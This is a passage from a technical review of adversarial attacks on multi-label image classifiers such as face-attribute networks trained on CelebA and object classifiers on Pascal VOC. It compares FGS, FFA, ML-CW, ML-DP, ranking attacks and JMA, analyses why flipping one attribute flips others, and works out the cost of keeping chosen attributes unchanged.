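With the fixed target and very small steps, the High Cheekbones score first falls to about 0.15, because the loss can't correct it until it has moved. It then recovers while the Smiling score moves the rest of the way to its target.

Rozsa and colleagues do not specify which of the two iterative versions they ran. They define the target vector as a function of the image x and write that each step recalculates "the applicable loss and its gradient" for the temporary image, which fits either version. A fixed target is plausible because the same people developed LOTS, where the target is an input to the algorithm and never changes. However, on MOON, iterative FFA flipped related attributes more often than the line search did, which would be odd if a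 fixed target had been constraining those attributes. This result isn't conclusive, because the two searches succeeded on different sets of images.

Even a fixed target does not guarantee that the other attributes keep their labels. It penalizes changes to their scores, but the attack may still change them if doing so moves the chosen score far enough. The stopping rule also tests only the chosen attribute, so the loop can end while another attribute is on the wrong side of its threshold.

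### Why plain FGS cannot choose an attribute

FGS on MOON raises the sum of 40 squared errors. The gradient of that sum is

∇ₓJ = 2 Σⱼ (fⱼ(x) − yⱼ) · ∇ₓfⱼ(x)

so each attribute counts in proportion to the gap between its score and its label. Suppose the attacker wants to flip Eyeglasses, which has the label +1 and a score of 0.9. The gap is 0.1. If the network is wrong about Big Nose on the same face, with the label +1 and a score of −0.5, that gap is 1.5, and Big Nose has 15 times as much weight. The perturbation then works mainly to make an existing mistake worse, and Eyeglasses may never flip. Rozsa and colleagues therefore used only FFA on MOON.

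The limitation comes from the loss, so an attacker can replace the loss and keep the sign step. The multi-label version of FGS in *Showing Many Labels in Multi-label Classification Models* (2024) measures the loss against a vector of the attacker's desired outputs instead of the true labels, which lets the attacker choose attributes. With a Euclidean loss, this version would also give the kept attributes some protection in the first step, which FFA does not. For example, if Young has a score of 0.6 and the attacker wants it to stay present, its desired value is +1, the gap is 0.4, and the gradient includes a term that pushes the Young score up.

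The attacker can also use only the chosen attribute's part of the loss. *Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency* (2022) describes such an attack and warns that it can also change many other labels. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) applies FGS to a classifier for one protected attribute that shares its internal layers with a second classifier. If the second classifier's output depends on the protected attribute, the perturbation may fool it too. This side effect is useful because it exposes the second classifier's bias.

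### FGS and FFA on separate networks

The separate networks allow a direct comparison because each has only one attribute to flip. Rozsa and colleagues drew 1,000 random images from the CelebA training set and tried to flip each of the 40 attributes on every image, which makes 40,000 decisions. The networks trained with the Euclidean loss got 36,210 of these right and 3,790 wrong, an error of 9.5%. This is close to their 9.20% error on the test set, so they had probably not memorised the training images.

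With the PASS cut-off at 0.95, line search flipped 23.0% of the correct decisions with FGS and 36.6% with FFA. The iterative versions flipped 40.5% with FGS and 59.7% with FFA. FFA could also flip almost every image that FGS could. On networks trained for only two passes through the data, line search produced 13,621 flips with FFA and 6,393 with FGS. The table shows the share of correct decisions that each method flipped at different PASS cut-offs, with FGS listed first.

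| Training loss and search | No cut-off | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, line search | 41.8% / 47.2% | 26.5% / 38.1% | 23.0% / 36.6% | 11.1% / 30.0% |
| Euclidean, iterative | 56.6% / 65.7% | 45.8% / 63.6% | 40.5% / 59.7% | 18.3% / 47.0% |
| Softmax, line search | 58.5% / 67.0% | 40.6% / 59.9% | 32.5% / 57.2% | 12.7% / 43.9% |
| Softmax, iterative | 88.5% / 80.5% | 78.5% / 80.4% | 67.5% / 78.4% | 21.9% / 64.8% |

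In the first row, FFA's lead over FGS is 5.4 percentage points without a PASS cut-off and 13.6 points with a cut-off of 0.95. That cut-off removes 45% of the FGS flips but only 22% of the FFA flips. Most of FFA's advantage at that cut-off therefore comes from making less visible changes, and a smaller part comes from flipping decisions that FGS could not flip at all.

For a network with one score and a Euclidean loss, FGS uses the gradient of the training loss, 2(f(x) − y) · ∂f(x)/∂x, and FFA uses f(x) · ∂f(x)/∂x. Both are multiples of the gradient of the score, so the two methods would search along the same line if it weren't for two differences. The first is that FGS moves away from the threshold when a score has overshot its label, whereas FFA always moves towards it. Rozsa and colleagues do not report how many scores had overshot.

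The second difference is that FGS keeps only the sign of each gradient entry. Suppose 1% of the colour values have gradient entries ten times as large as the rest. To change the score by the same amount, FFA would change those values about 5.5 times as much as FGS would, and the others about half as much as FGS would. FFA therefore adds less noise to smooth areas such as the background. Noise in these areas lowers PASS steeply, because even a little of it greatly changes the local contrast.

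Rozsa and colleagues had tested the effect of taking the sign in the paper that introduced PASS, using small networks that classify handwritten digits. They compared FGS with the fast gradient value method, which uses the same loss but keeps the gradient's values instead of only their signs. The value method made larger changes to individual pixels, yet its images had clearly higher PASS scores. Adding the sign to another of their attacks also lowered PASS. They did not repeat this test on attribute networks, but the widening gap at strict cut-offs would be expected if taking the sign lowers PASS there too.

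FGS did better than FFA in only one cell of the table above, iterative search on softmax networks without a cut-off. The other cases all concern decisions that were wrong before the attack, so a flip corrected them. For these, FGS led in 5 of 16 comparisons:

| Training loss and search | PASS cut-off | FGS | FFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, iterative | none | 78.3% | 75.4% |
| Softmax, line search | none | 91.1% | 90.6% |
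| Softmax, iterative | none | 96.7% | 91.1% |
| Softmax, iterative | 0.90 | 95.8% | 91.0% |
| Softmax, iterative | 0.95 | 94.8% | 90.7% |

Five of the six cells in which FGS led are for softmax networks, and a likely reason is how FFA handles these networks. A softmax network computes two scores per attribute, one for "present" and one for "absent", and chooses the label with the larger score. Rozsa and colleagues set the target for the larger score to 0 and leave the other unchanged. If the scores are 3 for "present" and −2 for "absent", the targets are 0 and −2, so the network would still choose "present". FFA can therefore reach its target without flipping the attribute, unless the score for "absent" happens to rise along the way. A line search can continue past the target, but an iterative search moves back towards it. The softmax loss depends on the difference between the two scores,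 so FGS lowers the larger score and raises the other until their order reverses.

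## Why flipping one attribute moves others

In an example from Rozsa and colleagues, MOON correctly classifies a woman in a photograph as wearing lipstick. Iterative FFA changes this prediction to "absent" with a perturbation too small to see (PASS 0.998), but the same perturbation also changes Attractive and Heavy Makeup to "absent". These other predictions change because their scores respond to the same changes in the pixels. Lipstick and heavy makeup do tend to appear on the same faces, and lipstick is a kind of makeup, but the perturbation acts only on the network.

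### Co-occurrence, meaning and gradients

Two labels co-occur if faces with one have the other more often than chance would predict. *SwordBench* (2026) reports that in CelebA's training images, 99.96% of the faces labelled Mustache are also labelled Male, and 99.91% of those labelled Wearing Lipstick are also labelled No Beard. Such patterns often don't hold in reverse. Most men have no moustache, since only 4.1% of the faces have one. A correlation coefficient doesn't show this one-way dependence. If half of all faces were Male and every moustache belonged to one of them, the correlation between the two labels would be only about 0.21.

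Some attributes are linked by meaning, regardless of the data. Goatee, for example, excludes No Beard. Lipstick doesn't rule out a beard, even though the two almost never appear together in CelebA. Labels can also be linked by meaning without being correlated. Wu and colleagues point out that a hat hides the part of the head needed to judge Bald, yet *MANCE* (2026), a paper on removing concepts from a network's internal representations, gives a correlation of 0.00 between Bald and Wearing Hat.

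An attacker can exploit a link in meaning between attributes only if the network has learned it. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) relies on such learned links to attack text classifiers. It hypothesizes that a perturbation computed to change a sentence's overall sentiment from "positive" will also change finer labels, such as "joy" and "love".

The gradients of two attribute scores are aligned if the same pixel changes raise both scores. The usual measure of alignment is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Training on labels that often occur together can align the gradients, because the network can use signs of one attribute as evidence for the other.

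In *Attention IoU*, Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared label correlation with the parts of the face that CelebA classifiers use. They computed attention maps, which mark the regions that contribute most to an attribute's output, and measured how much each attribute's map overlaps with the map for Male. Scores range from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical maps.

| Attribute | Correlation with Male in the predictions (ignoring sign) | Overlap with the Male map |
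|---|---|---|
| Wearing Lipstick | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Mustache | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Wavy Hair | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| Blond Hair | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.26 | 0.86 |

Blond Hair and Wavy Hair correlate with Male about equally, but Blond Hair's map overlaps more with Male's. Serianni and colleagues retrained the classifiers on subsets of the data in which the correlation with Male ranged from −0.5 to −0.1. Weakening the correlation reduced the overlap for Wavy Hair but had no significant effect for Blond Hair. They suspect an unlabelled feature connects Blond Hair with Male. If so, balancing the labels would not separate the two attributes.

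The overlap can also vary between faces. For Mustache, it is 0.94 on faces not labelled Male, 0.84 on men with a moustache and 0.82 on men without one. The classifiers seem to rule out a moustache on women mainly by detecting that they are women, and to rely more on other features for men.

The maps show which region affects a classifier's output but not which features of that region matter, so overlapping maps do not prove that the gradients are aligned. For example, Eyeglasses and Male both depend on the area around the eyes. When Serianni and colleagues trained classifiers only on faces with glasses, the map for Male moved to the mouth, which suggests that the two attributes depend on different features of the same region.

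*Deep Feature Consistent Variational Autoencoder* (2016) compared the directions that represent attributes inside a model that generates faces. The direction for Attractive correlated positively with the one for makeup and negatively with those for Male and Gray Hair. The direction for Smiling had almost no correlation with most of the others. These results show that a network trained on faces can represent different attributes along related directions, although these directions are not the pixel gradients of a classifier.

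### The condition for a collateral flip

Let f₁ and f₂ be the scores of two attributes, and g₁ and g₂ their gradients at the original image. Under the linear approximation used earlier for FFA, the distances to their boundaries are

d₁ = |f₁| / ‖g₁‖ and d₂ = |f₂| / ‖g₂‖

The shortest perturbation that brings the first score to its threshold has length d₁. It points along g₁ if the score has to rise and against g₁ if it has to fall. Let u₁ be the unit vector in that direction, u₂ the corresponding vector for the second attribute, and c = u₁ · u₂ the cosine between them. Moving the image by d₁ along u₁ brings it closer to the second boundary by c · d₁. The second attribute therefore flips as well if

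c · d₁ > d₂

If both attributes are present or both are absent, c equals the cosine between their gradients. If only one is present, c is the negative of that cosine. For example, suppose the gradients of Goatee and No Beard have a cosine of −0.8. On a clean-shaven man, an attack on Goatee has to raise its score, which lowers the No Beard score towards its threshold, so c is 0.8. On a man with sideburns but no goatee, both attributes are absent and c is −0.8. Raising the Goatee score then moves the No Beard score further below its threshold, so No Beard cannot flip.

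The condition is asymmetric even though the cosine is the same in both directions. Suppose the cosine c is 0.8 and the image is 1.0 from the first attribute's boundary and 0.5 from the second's. Flipping the first attribute moves the image 0.8 towards the second boundary, so both attributes flip. Flipping the second moves the image only 0.4 towards the first boundary, which leaves it 0.6 away, so the first attribute doesn't flip.

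Since c cannot exceed 1, a collateral flip is possible only if the second attribute is closer to its boundary than the first. So if flipping one attribute also flips another, the reverse cannot happen on the same face, at least under the linear approximation. Both directions can occur across different faces, because the distances vary.

This asymmetry can arise when one attribute implies another, as a goatee implies a beard. A network that minimised the Euclidean loss perfectly would give each attribute a score of 2p − 1, where p is the share of similar-looking faces that have the attribute. Suppose that 10% of the faces similar to a lightly stubbled man have a goatee and 30% have any beard. His scores would be −0.8 for Goatee and 0.4 for No Beard. If the two gradients are equally long, his face is twice as far from the Goatee boundary as from the No Beard boundary. The share of beards can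 never be smaller than the share of goatees, so on a face with neither, the No Beard score is never further from 0 than the Goatee score. Real networks only approximate these shares, and may not do so on perturbed images.

### Collateral flips on separate networks and on MOON

Rozsa and colleagues used line-search FFA to perturb faces until they fooled the network for one attribute, then ran those faces through the separate networks for the other attributes. Most perturbations had no effect on the other attributes. The clearest exception was Goatee, where 26% of the perturbations also flipped No Beard. Perturbations for Chubby, Double Chin, Pale Skin and Young also affected Attractive. FFA had found no adversarial perturbations to test for Wearing Earrings or Wearing Hat.

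Flipping one attribute should rarely flip another if the gradients of their networks are mostly unrelated. Two random directions in a space of 116,412 colour values typically have a cosine of about 0.003. At that cosine, the second attribute would flip only if it were about 340 times closer to its boundary than the first. But the gradients of real networks are not random, because networks trained on the same faces can learn similar patterns. Perturbations affected other attributes more often when they were computed on networks after only two passes through the data. About half of those for Pale Skin flipped Heavy Makeup on the fully trained Heavy Makeup network. Rozsa and colleagues do not explain the increase.

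They then counted how often a perturbation for one of MOON's attributes changed its other decisions. Collateral flips were more common than between separate networks:

| Attribute under attack | Attribute that also flips | Share of perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Goatee, Mustache or Sideburns | No Beard | over 70% |
| Blurry, Chubby, Double Chin, Receding Hairline or Young | Attractive | over 50% |
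| Bald, Chubby, Double Chin, Gray Hair or Receding Hairline | Big Nose | "often" |

Attacks on No Beard did not flip Goatee, Mustache or Sideburns nearly as often. This fits what the labels mean, since a face with any of the three has facial hair, but a bearded face need not have any particular one of them. The rise from 26% to over 70% for Goatee probably overstates the effect of sharing a network, because the 26% comes from line-search FFA, while Rozsa and colleagues give the figure of over 70% as an example for iterative FFA.

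MOON's scores have more opportunity to move together, because each is a weighted sum of the same internal features h(x):

fᵢ(x) = wᵢ · h(x) + bᵢ

If J is the matrix of derivatives of these features with respect to the pixels, the dot product of two gradients is

gᵢ · gⱼ = wᵢᵀ J Jᵀ wⱼ

When two attributes share a network, their gradients can align because the attributes give similar weights to the same features, or because different features respond to the same pixels. Separate networks share neither weights nor features, so their gradients align only if training happens to produce similar patterns in both.

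Distance to the decision boundary may explain why Attractive flips so easily. About half of CelebA's faces have this label, and people often disagree about it, so the scores of many faces probably lie close to the boundary, where a small change aimed at another attribute is enough to flip the label.

Distance from the threshold may also explain why attacks on other attributes never flipped Bald, Blurry, Pale Skin, Wearing Hat or Wearing Necktie. Rozsa and colleagues attribute this to a lack of relation with other attributes. That can't be the whole explanation for Blurry, because attacks on Blurry flipped Attractive in over half of cases. If raising Blurry's score along its gradient lowers Attractive's score on a given face, then lowering Attractive's score along its own gradient must also raise Blurry's, because both effects depend on the dot product of the two gradients. Blurry may start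 too far from its threshold to flip. The same argument applies to Bald, since attacks on Bald often flip Big Nose.

### Interference between features

Research on superposition suggests why even attributes with no obvious connection can move together. A network is in superposition if it represents more features than it has dimensions, so some features' directions cannot be perpendicular. Activating one feature then partly activates others, which is called interference. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) explains that an attacker can slightly activate many features that overlap with a target feature, and these small effects add up. A network can learn to suppress weak interference, but only while the total stays limited.

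Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this on classifiers of everyday images. In one example, a perturbation that made the network classify a truck as a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". They then measured how well overlaps between the output weights predicted such side effects, leaving out the two classes directly involved. On a dataset with ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the network had to pass everything through a two-dimensional layer and 0.16 when that layer had ten dimensions. The two-dimensional layer also cut accuracy from 89.3% to 58.7%. The effect also appeared in networks without a narrow layer, where stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduced the effective number of dimensions from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from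 0.14 to 0.79.

The overlaps were similar in networks trained from different random starting points. If MOON behaves the same way, retraining it would not remove its collateral flips. However, those networks choose one class per image, whereas MOON predicts 40 attributes, and its last internal layer has far more dimensions than those attributes need. Superposition may therefore cause MOON's collateral flips, but nobody has shown that it does.

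The same experiments show that co-occurrence alone does not imply aligned gradients. Stevinson and colleagues trained a small artificial network in which certain features always appeared in pairs. The two features in each pair ended up with perpendicular directions, which reduced interference between them. In the image classifiers, classes that looked alike, such as cats and dogs, had more similar directions. Gradient alignment may thus depend more on shared visible features than on how often two attributes' labels occur together.

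### Why iterative FFA causes more collateral flips

Iterative FFA caused more collateral flips on MOON than line search did, even though its perturbations were less visible. Rozsa and colleagues call this result astonishing but do not explain it. If the scores were exactly linear, recalculating the gradient would not cause more collateral flips. The explanations below are conjectures.

The two methods succeeded on different images. With the PASS cut-off at 0.95, iterative FFA flipped 73.8% of MOON's correct decisions, compared with 44.0% for line search. At least 40% of the iterative successes therefore came from cases where line search failed. In those cases, the target attribute may have been further from its boundary, and a larger d₁ makes a collateral flip more likely. Suppose a certain collateral flip occurs in 60% of the easier cases, where line search succeeded, and 80% of the harder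 ones. The collateral flip rate would then be 60% for line search and about 68% for iterative FFA, even if both methods had the same effect on any given face.

Iterative FFA recalculates the gradients at every step, and they may also become more closely aligned, in the same or opposite directions. If the Goatee and No Beard gradients become more opposed as the Goatee score rises, iterative FFA will lower the No Beard score further by the time Goatee flips. The perturbation can still be smaller, because following the current gradient raises the Goatee score more efficiently.

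Overshooting probably plays a smaller part. Iterative FFA stops only after a full step has crossed the boundary, and the extra distance could flip another attribute that was already close to changing.

Comparing the methods only on faces where both succeed would remove the difference in images. Recording the other attributes' scores when the chosen attribute reaches its threshold would remove the effect of overshooting. Any remaining difference would suggest that the changing gradients are responsible. Rozsa and colleagues report neither comparison.

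### Label correlation in attacks on chest X-rays

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack*, found that predicted labels appeared together more often under attack. They attacked CheXNet, a multi-label network that detects 14 diseases in chest X-rays, using projected gradient descent, an iterative variant of FGS that limits the change to each pixel. They then counted how often each pair of diseases appeared in the predictions for 22,433 test images. The count for pairs that included Infiltration rose from 38,000 to 210,000, and they concluded that the correlation between labels had become "more tight".

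These counts would also rise if the network simply predicted more diseases, so they do not establish a stronger correlation. Both totals exceed the number of images, so they presumably add up Infiltration's pairings with other labels. That gives about 1.7 pairings per image before the attack and 9.4 after it. If two diseases are predicted independently and each appears in 10% of the predictions, they appear together in 1%. If each appears in 80%, they appear together in 64%, but their correlation is still zero.

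The attack probably caused much of the increase directly. It raised the total loss, and for a disease that the network correctly marks as absent, raising the loss means pushing the score towards "present". Xu and colleagues similarly suggest that the attack pushes the classifier towards irrelevant labels. Many of the new labels may therefore be direct effects of the attack rather than collateral flips. The experiment on MOON separates the two more clearly, because each perturbation targets one attribute and stops once it flips. A comparable test on CheXNet would attack one disease at a time and count the changes in the other 13.

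## Holding chosen attributes in place

An attacker who wants MOON to stop detecting lipstick on a face but still detect heavy makeup has to build both goals into the attack. Preserving the heavy makeup prediction usually requires a larger perturbation. The increase depends on how closely the gradients of the two attributes are aligned and on how strictly the attacker preserves that prediction.

### What a kept attribute costs

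Suppose a network has two linear scores with a threshold of 0. Wearing Lipstick starts at 1.0 and Heavy Makeup at 0.5. Both gradients have length 1, and the cosine between them is 0.8. An attacker who wants to flip Wearing Lipstick can treat Heavy Makeup in three ways:

- **Ignore it.** The shortest perturbation that brings Wearing Lipstick to its threshold has length 1.00. It also lowers Heavy Makeup by 0.8, to −0.3, so both attributes flip.
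- **Stop it at its threshold.** If Heavy Makeup may fall to 0 but no further, the shortest perturbation has length 1.12.
- **Freeze its score.** If Heavy Makeup has to stay at 0.5, the length rises to 1.67.

All three lengths come from one formula. If the first score has to change by d₁ and the second by d₂, and c is the cosine between the gradients, the shortest perturbation that does this has the squared length

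‖η‖² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2c · d₁d₂) / (1 − c²)

Stopping Heavy Makeup at its threshold means d₁ = −1 and d₂ = −0.5, which gives a squared length of 0.45/0.36 = 1.25 and a length of 1.12. Freezing it means d₂ = 0, which gives a squared length of 1/0.36 = 2.78 and a length of 1.67. The frozen version combines a step of 2.78 against the lipstick gradient with a step of 2.22 along the makeup gradient. Because the two gradients are so similar, these steps largely cancel out, and the attacker makes pixel changes that achieve little.

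The cost climbs steeply as the gradients become more similar:

| Cosine between the gradients | Ignore the second attribute | Stop it at its threshold | Freeze its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.15 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.67 |
| 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.75 | 3.20 |
| 0.99 | 1.00 | 3.61 | 7.09 |

Keeping an attribute's yes-or-no answer carries no penalty if the attack would not have flipped it. If Heavy Makeup had started at 0.9, the direct attack would have left it at 0.1. The penalty for freezing the score would still have been 1.67, because it does not depend on where the score starts. An attacker who only needs the same yes-or-no answers should therefore not freeze scores. Iterative FFA does freeze them if its target vector stays fixed at the original values.

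Freezing many attributes weakly linked to the target can lengthen the perturbation as much as freezing one strongly linked attribute. Freezing a single attribute whose gradient has a cosine of 0.15 with the target's increases the length by only about 1%. Freezing 39 such attributes, with gradients perpendicular to one another, increases it to 2.86 times the original. But under the linear approximation, a keep set rarely makes the attack impossible. An image has far more colour values than MOON has scores, so some direction changes the target's score and leaves the other 39 fixed, unless the target's gradient is an exact linear combination of theirs. The more practical risk is that the perturbation becomes visible.

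### A penalty method tested on faces

Chhabra, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Anonymizing k-Facial Attributes via Adversarial Perturbations*, criticised FFA for giving the user no control over the other attributes. They wanted people to be able to hide chosen attributes in photographs they share and leave the rest readable. Their method has a suppressed set (the target set) and a preserved set (the keep set), and it ignores all other attributes.

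The method looks for a perturbed image x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + Σᵢ max(−m, Pᵢ(unwanted) − Pᵢ(wanted))

The sum runs over both the suppressed and the preserved attributes. The wanted answer is the opposite of the original answer for a suppressed attribute and the same as the original for a preserved one. P is the probability that the network assigns to each answer, and m is a confidence margin between 0 and 1. Each term falls until the probability of the wanted answer exceeds that of the other answer by m, and then stays constant.

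With a margin of 0.1, the wanted answer needs a probability of at least 0.55. If Heavy Makeup is in the preserved set and starts at 0.90, its probability can fall to 0.55 before the penalty begins to rise. The method therefore preserves the answer with a small margin, but not the original score. In the linear example, keeping Heavy Makeup at or above 0.1 instead of 0 would raise the length from 1.12 to 1.20.

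Chhabra and colleagues attacked VGGFace, a face recognition network that they had retrained to classify attributes. They had full access to its weights and ran 10,000 optimisation steps. In the first experiment on the CelebA test set, they suppressed Male, Smiling and Attractive together, without requiring any other attributes to stay the same. They attacked only images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

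| Original answer | Faces classified correctly before the attack | Answers flipped by the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 87.7% | 96.1% |
| Not Male | 80.4% | 100% |
| Smiling | 64.6% | 99.98% |
| Not Smiling | 75.3% | 99.9% |
| Attractive | 89.3% | 99.7% |
| Not Attractive | 71.6% | 99.6% |

Every flip rate is above 96%. All three attributes flipped together on at least 95.6% of the images, even if no two failures fell on the same image. However, the classifier was weak. It missed more than a third of the smiling faces, so many of those it did recognise may have been close to the decision boundary and easy to flip. Chhabra and colleagues show example pictures but give no figures for the size of the perturbations, so their flip rates are hard to compare with those of FFA at a PASS cut-off.

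Their second experiment added two attributes to preserve, Heavy Makeup and High Cheekbones. Preserving Heavy Makeup is demanding because it can flip together with Attractive, one of the suppressed attributes, as it did in the lipstick attack on MOON. With the margin at 0.1, the score distributions for Male, Smiling and Attractive reversed, while those for the two preserved attributes stayed much the same.

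The only evidence of preservation is a set of histograms, which show how many faces have each score but not which faces. If 500 faces lost Heavy Makeup and 500 others gained it, the histogram could look the same. The histograms suggest that the preserved attributes did not shift as a group, but they don't show how many of those attributes flipped on individual faces or the share of faces on which all five attributes were classified as intended.

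### ML-CW

For their four methods, Song and colleagues report the counts that the face experiment lacks, but they used photographs of everyday scenes. Their main test used 1,000 such photographs from Pascal VOC 2007. The goal was to reverse two labels, one for an object that was present and one for an object that was absent, while keeping the other 18. The network gives each label a score between 0 and 1, with a threshold of 0.5.

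| Method | Root-mean-square pixel change | Targets missed | Kept labels disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGS, one step | 5.93 | 90.5% | 0.64% |
| Fast gradient, one step | 5.87 | 91.0% | 1.83% |
| ML-CW | 2.45 | 5.0% | 0.39% |
| ML-DP | 11.07 | 71.5% | 0.84% |
| Rank I | 3.21 | 19.0% | 4.17% |
| Rank II | 5.22 | 0.0% | 0.56% |

The fast gradient method in the second row is FGS without the sign function. Both methods take one step using only the gradient at the original image, so they can't adjust when that step affects a label differently than expected.

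ML-CW works much like the method for faces. With the threshold at 0 for simplicity, and with sᵢ as +1 for a label that was originally present and −1 for one that was absent, it minimises

‖η‖ + λ · [Σ over targets max(0, sᵢfᵢ(x + η)) + Σ over kept labels max(0, −sᵢfᵢ(x + η))]

Each target attribute adds to the penalty until it crosses its threshold. The attributes to be kept add to the penalty only if they cross theirs, so at the start they contribute nothing to the gradient, as in the first step of FFA. If one crosses later, its penalty term pushes it back.

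The weight λ controls how much the attack can perturb the image to satisfy a condition. In the lipstick example, a λ of 0.5 would leave the image unchanged, because moving it by 1 unit would add 1 to the first term and reduce the penalty by only 0.5. Any λ above about 1.5 leads to the solution of length 1.12. The right value for a real network is unknown, so Song and colleagues start at 100,000 and search over ten rounds, with up to 1,000 gradient steps in each. Of all the images they try, they choose the one that satisfies the most conditions, breaking ties by smallest perturbation. This rule counts missing a target the same as changing one label that should have stayed fixed.

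ML-CW has no safety margin. When Song and colleagues used it to remove the label "person" from 100 images, the "person" scores averaged close to 0.5. The attack missed 7% of the targets and disturbed 0.32% of the kept labels. Adding "sheep" to images without sheep was about as hard, with 8% of targets missed and 0.32% of kept labels disturbed.

### ML-DP

ML-DP adapts DeepFool, an attack that treats the network as linear near the current image and solves for the smallest step to the boundary. With many labels, there is one condition per label: each target has to reach its threshold, and each kept label must not cross its own. These are inequalities, but ML-DP solves them as equations. If the columns of P are the gradients, with signs to match the conditions, and q lists the gaps between the scores and their thresholds, the step is

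Δη = P(PᵀP)⁻¹q

Multiplying both sides by Pᵀ gives PᵀΔη = q, so every gap closes exactly, including those of the kept labels. Even if a kept label's score was safe, it moves to its threshold along with the target scores.

Moving the kept labels can make the perturbation much larger than necessary. If Heavy Makeup started at 2.0 in the lipstick example, the direct attack would lower it only to 1.2, so keeping it would require no extra perturbation. ML-DP would lower it to 0, which takes a perturbation of length 2.24 instead of 1.00. With two targets and 18 kept labels, all equally far from their thresholds and with perpendicular gradients, moving all 20 takes a perturbation √10 (about 3.2) times as long as moving only the targets. In the test, ML-DP's perturbations were 4.5 times as large as ML-CW's, and moving the kept labels is a likely reason for much of the excess.

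Two other causes may have contributed. First, Tondi, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *JMA*, point out that ML-DP uses the final scores, whose gradients can almost vanish. A label with a score of 0.999 lies on a nearly flat part of the sigmoid, the S-shaped function that turns the network's raw output into a value between 0 and 1. The raw output would have to fall by 6.9 to bring the score to 0.5, but a linear estimate from the flat part gives a fall of about 500. Second, the pseudocode for ML-DP adds the running total of all earlier steps to the image each time, rather than only the newest step, as one would expect. If the program did the same, it would have counted the early steps several times.

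ML-DP still disturbed fewer than 1% of the kept labels, which seems odd for a method that pushes them all to their thresholds. The selection rule may explain this. The original photograph already satisfies 18 of the 20 conditions, so the program discards any attempt that disturbs more labels than it fixes. The program can therefore disturb few labels and still miss most of the targets.

### Rank I and Rank II

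The two ranking methods compare the scores of an image's labels with each other instead of with thresholds. Rank I aims to place every label that should be present above every label that should be absent, with the free labels in between. Its penalty compares the exponential of the highest score among labels that should be absent with that of the lowest score among labels that should be present. Using exponentials penalizes large errors more heavily.

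Ranking attributes in the right order does not guarantee that the network labels them as the attacker wants. Suppose a network gives a face 0.99 for Smiling, 0.98 for Eyeglasses and 0.01 for Bald, and the attacker wants to remove only the glasses. Smiling already ranks above the other two, so the penalty is zero and Rank I leaves the image unchanged, with Eyeglasses still at 0.98. When Song and colleagues used Rank I to remove "person", the average pixel change was only 0.14 and the attack failed on 98% of the targets.

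Rank II adds two conditions. A removed label must score lower than every label that was absent from the start, and an added label must score higher than every label that was already present. In the example, Eyeglasses would have to score lower than Bald, which means under 0.01. With these conditions, the attack on "person" removed that label from all 100 images without changing any other labels, though its pixel change of 5.21 was more than three times ML-CW's 1.57.

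Rank II was worse at adding labels. It missed 15% of the targets when adding "sheep", because most of these images contain few objects. If none of the existing labels has a high score, "sheep" can rank first and still be below 0.5.

In the main test, Rank II changed every target label and disturbed about 100 of the labels it was meant to keep across the 1,000 images, so at least 90% of the images came out exactly as intended. ML-CW achieved this for 83% to 95% of images, with about half the pixel change. On Pascal VOC 2012, a closely related dataset, both methods got at least about 95% of the images completely right, and ML-CW again needed less than half the pixel change.

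Ranking suits MOON poorly because MOON uses fixed thresholds. Rank I and Rank II compare a photograph's Smiling score with its Bald score, but even a search that ranks faces by score compares Smiling scores across different photographs.

### Solving for the smallest selective perturbation

Later work returned to the inequalities that ML-DP replaced with equations. MLA-LP, which Nan Zhou and colleagues published in 2020, uses linear programming, a standard way to minimise a quantity under linear conditions. It minimises the largest change to any colour value. As *Showing Many Labels in Multi-label Classification Models* gives it, the condition is

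∇ₓL(y*, f(x)) · η ≤ L(y*, t) − L(y*, f(x))

where y* is the list of wanted answers, t the list of thresholds and L the loss. In words, the loss has to fall at least to the value it would have if the scores were at their thresholds.

The formula does not specify whether L is a separate loss for each label or one total, and the effect on kept labels depends on which it is. With separate losses, a kept label may drift towards its threshold but not past it, whereas in a single total, a large improvement on one label could offset a failure on another. A single total would also give the linear program a simple solution, because the smallest change that lowers one loss by a set amount moves every colour value equally, in a direction set by the sign of its gradient. Each step would then be an FGS step with a calculated size.

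Tondi and colleagues expect MLA-LP to disturb untargeted labels less than ML-DP does. But MLA-LP performed poorly in *Showing Many Labels in Multi-label Classification Models*, where attacks try to make a network report as many objects as possible in pictures of everyday scenes. On one network trained on Pascal VOC 2012, MLA-LP got two labels to show in 66% of the images, three in 32% and five in 5%, while ML-CW got all 20 to show in 99.4%. The test doesn't require any label to stay absent, so it measures an attack's strength more than its selectivity.

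JMA, the attack of Tondi and colleagues, solves the inequalities directly. For any set of score changes, it first works out the shortest perturbation that would produce them, using the same reasoning as the formula for two attributes. Among the sets that give every label the wanted answer, it then looks for the one that needs the shortest perturbation. The result is a weighted sum of the labels' gradients, with each gradient pointing towards the wanted answer and no weight negative. A kept label that would not flip anyway gets a weight of zero. In the lipstick example, Wearing Lipstick has a weight of 1.67 and Heavy Makeup 0.83. If Heavy Makeup had started at 0.9, the weights would be 1 and 0.

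This solution is exact only for a linear network. If the full step misses, JMA moves the image a short distance in the same direction and computes the gradients again. Once the classifier gives the intended labels, JMA searches back towards the original image for a smaller perturbation. It also works with the raw outputs, before the sigmoid flattens them. The method needs the gradients to be linearly independent. Tondi and colleagues found that they always were when the number of steps was small, but that after many steps they occasionally were not, and the attack then failed.

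The evaluation of JMA used 200 correctly classified images from Pascal VOC 2012 and randomly chosen targets. An attack counted as successful only if all 20 predicted labels matched the desired ones, so every label that the attacker did not target had to stay unchanged.

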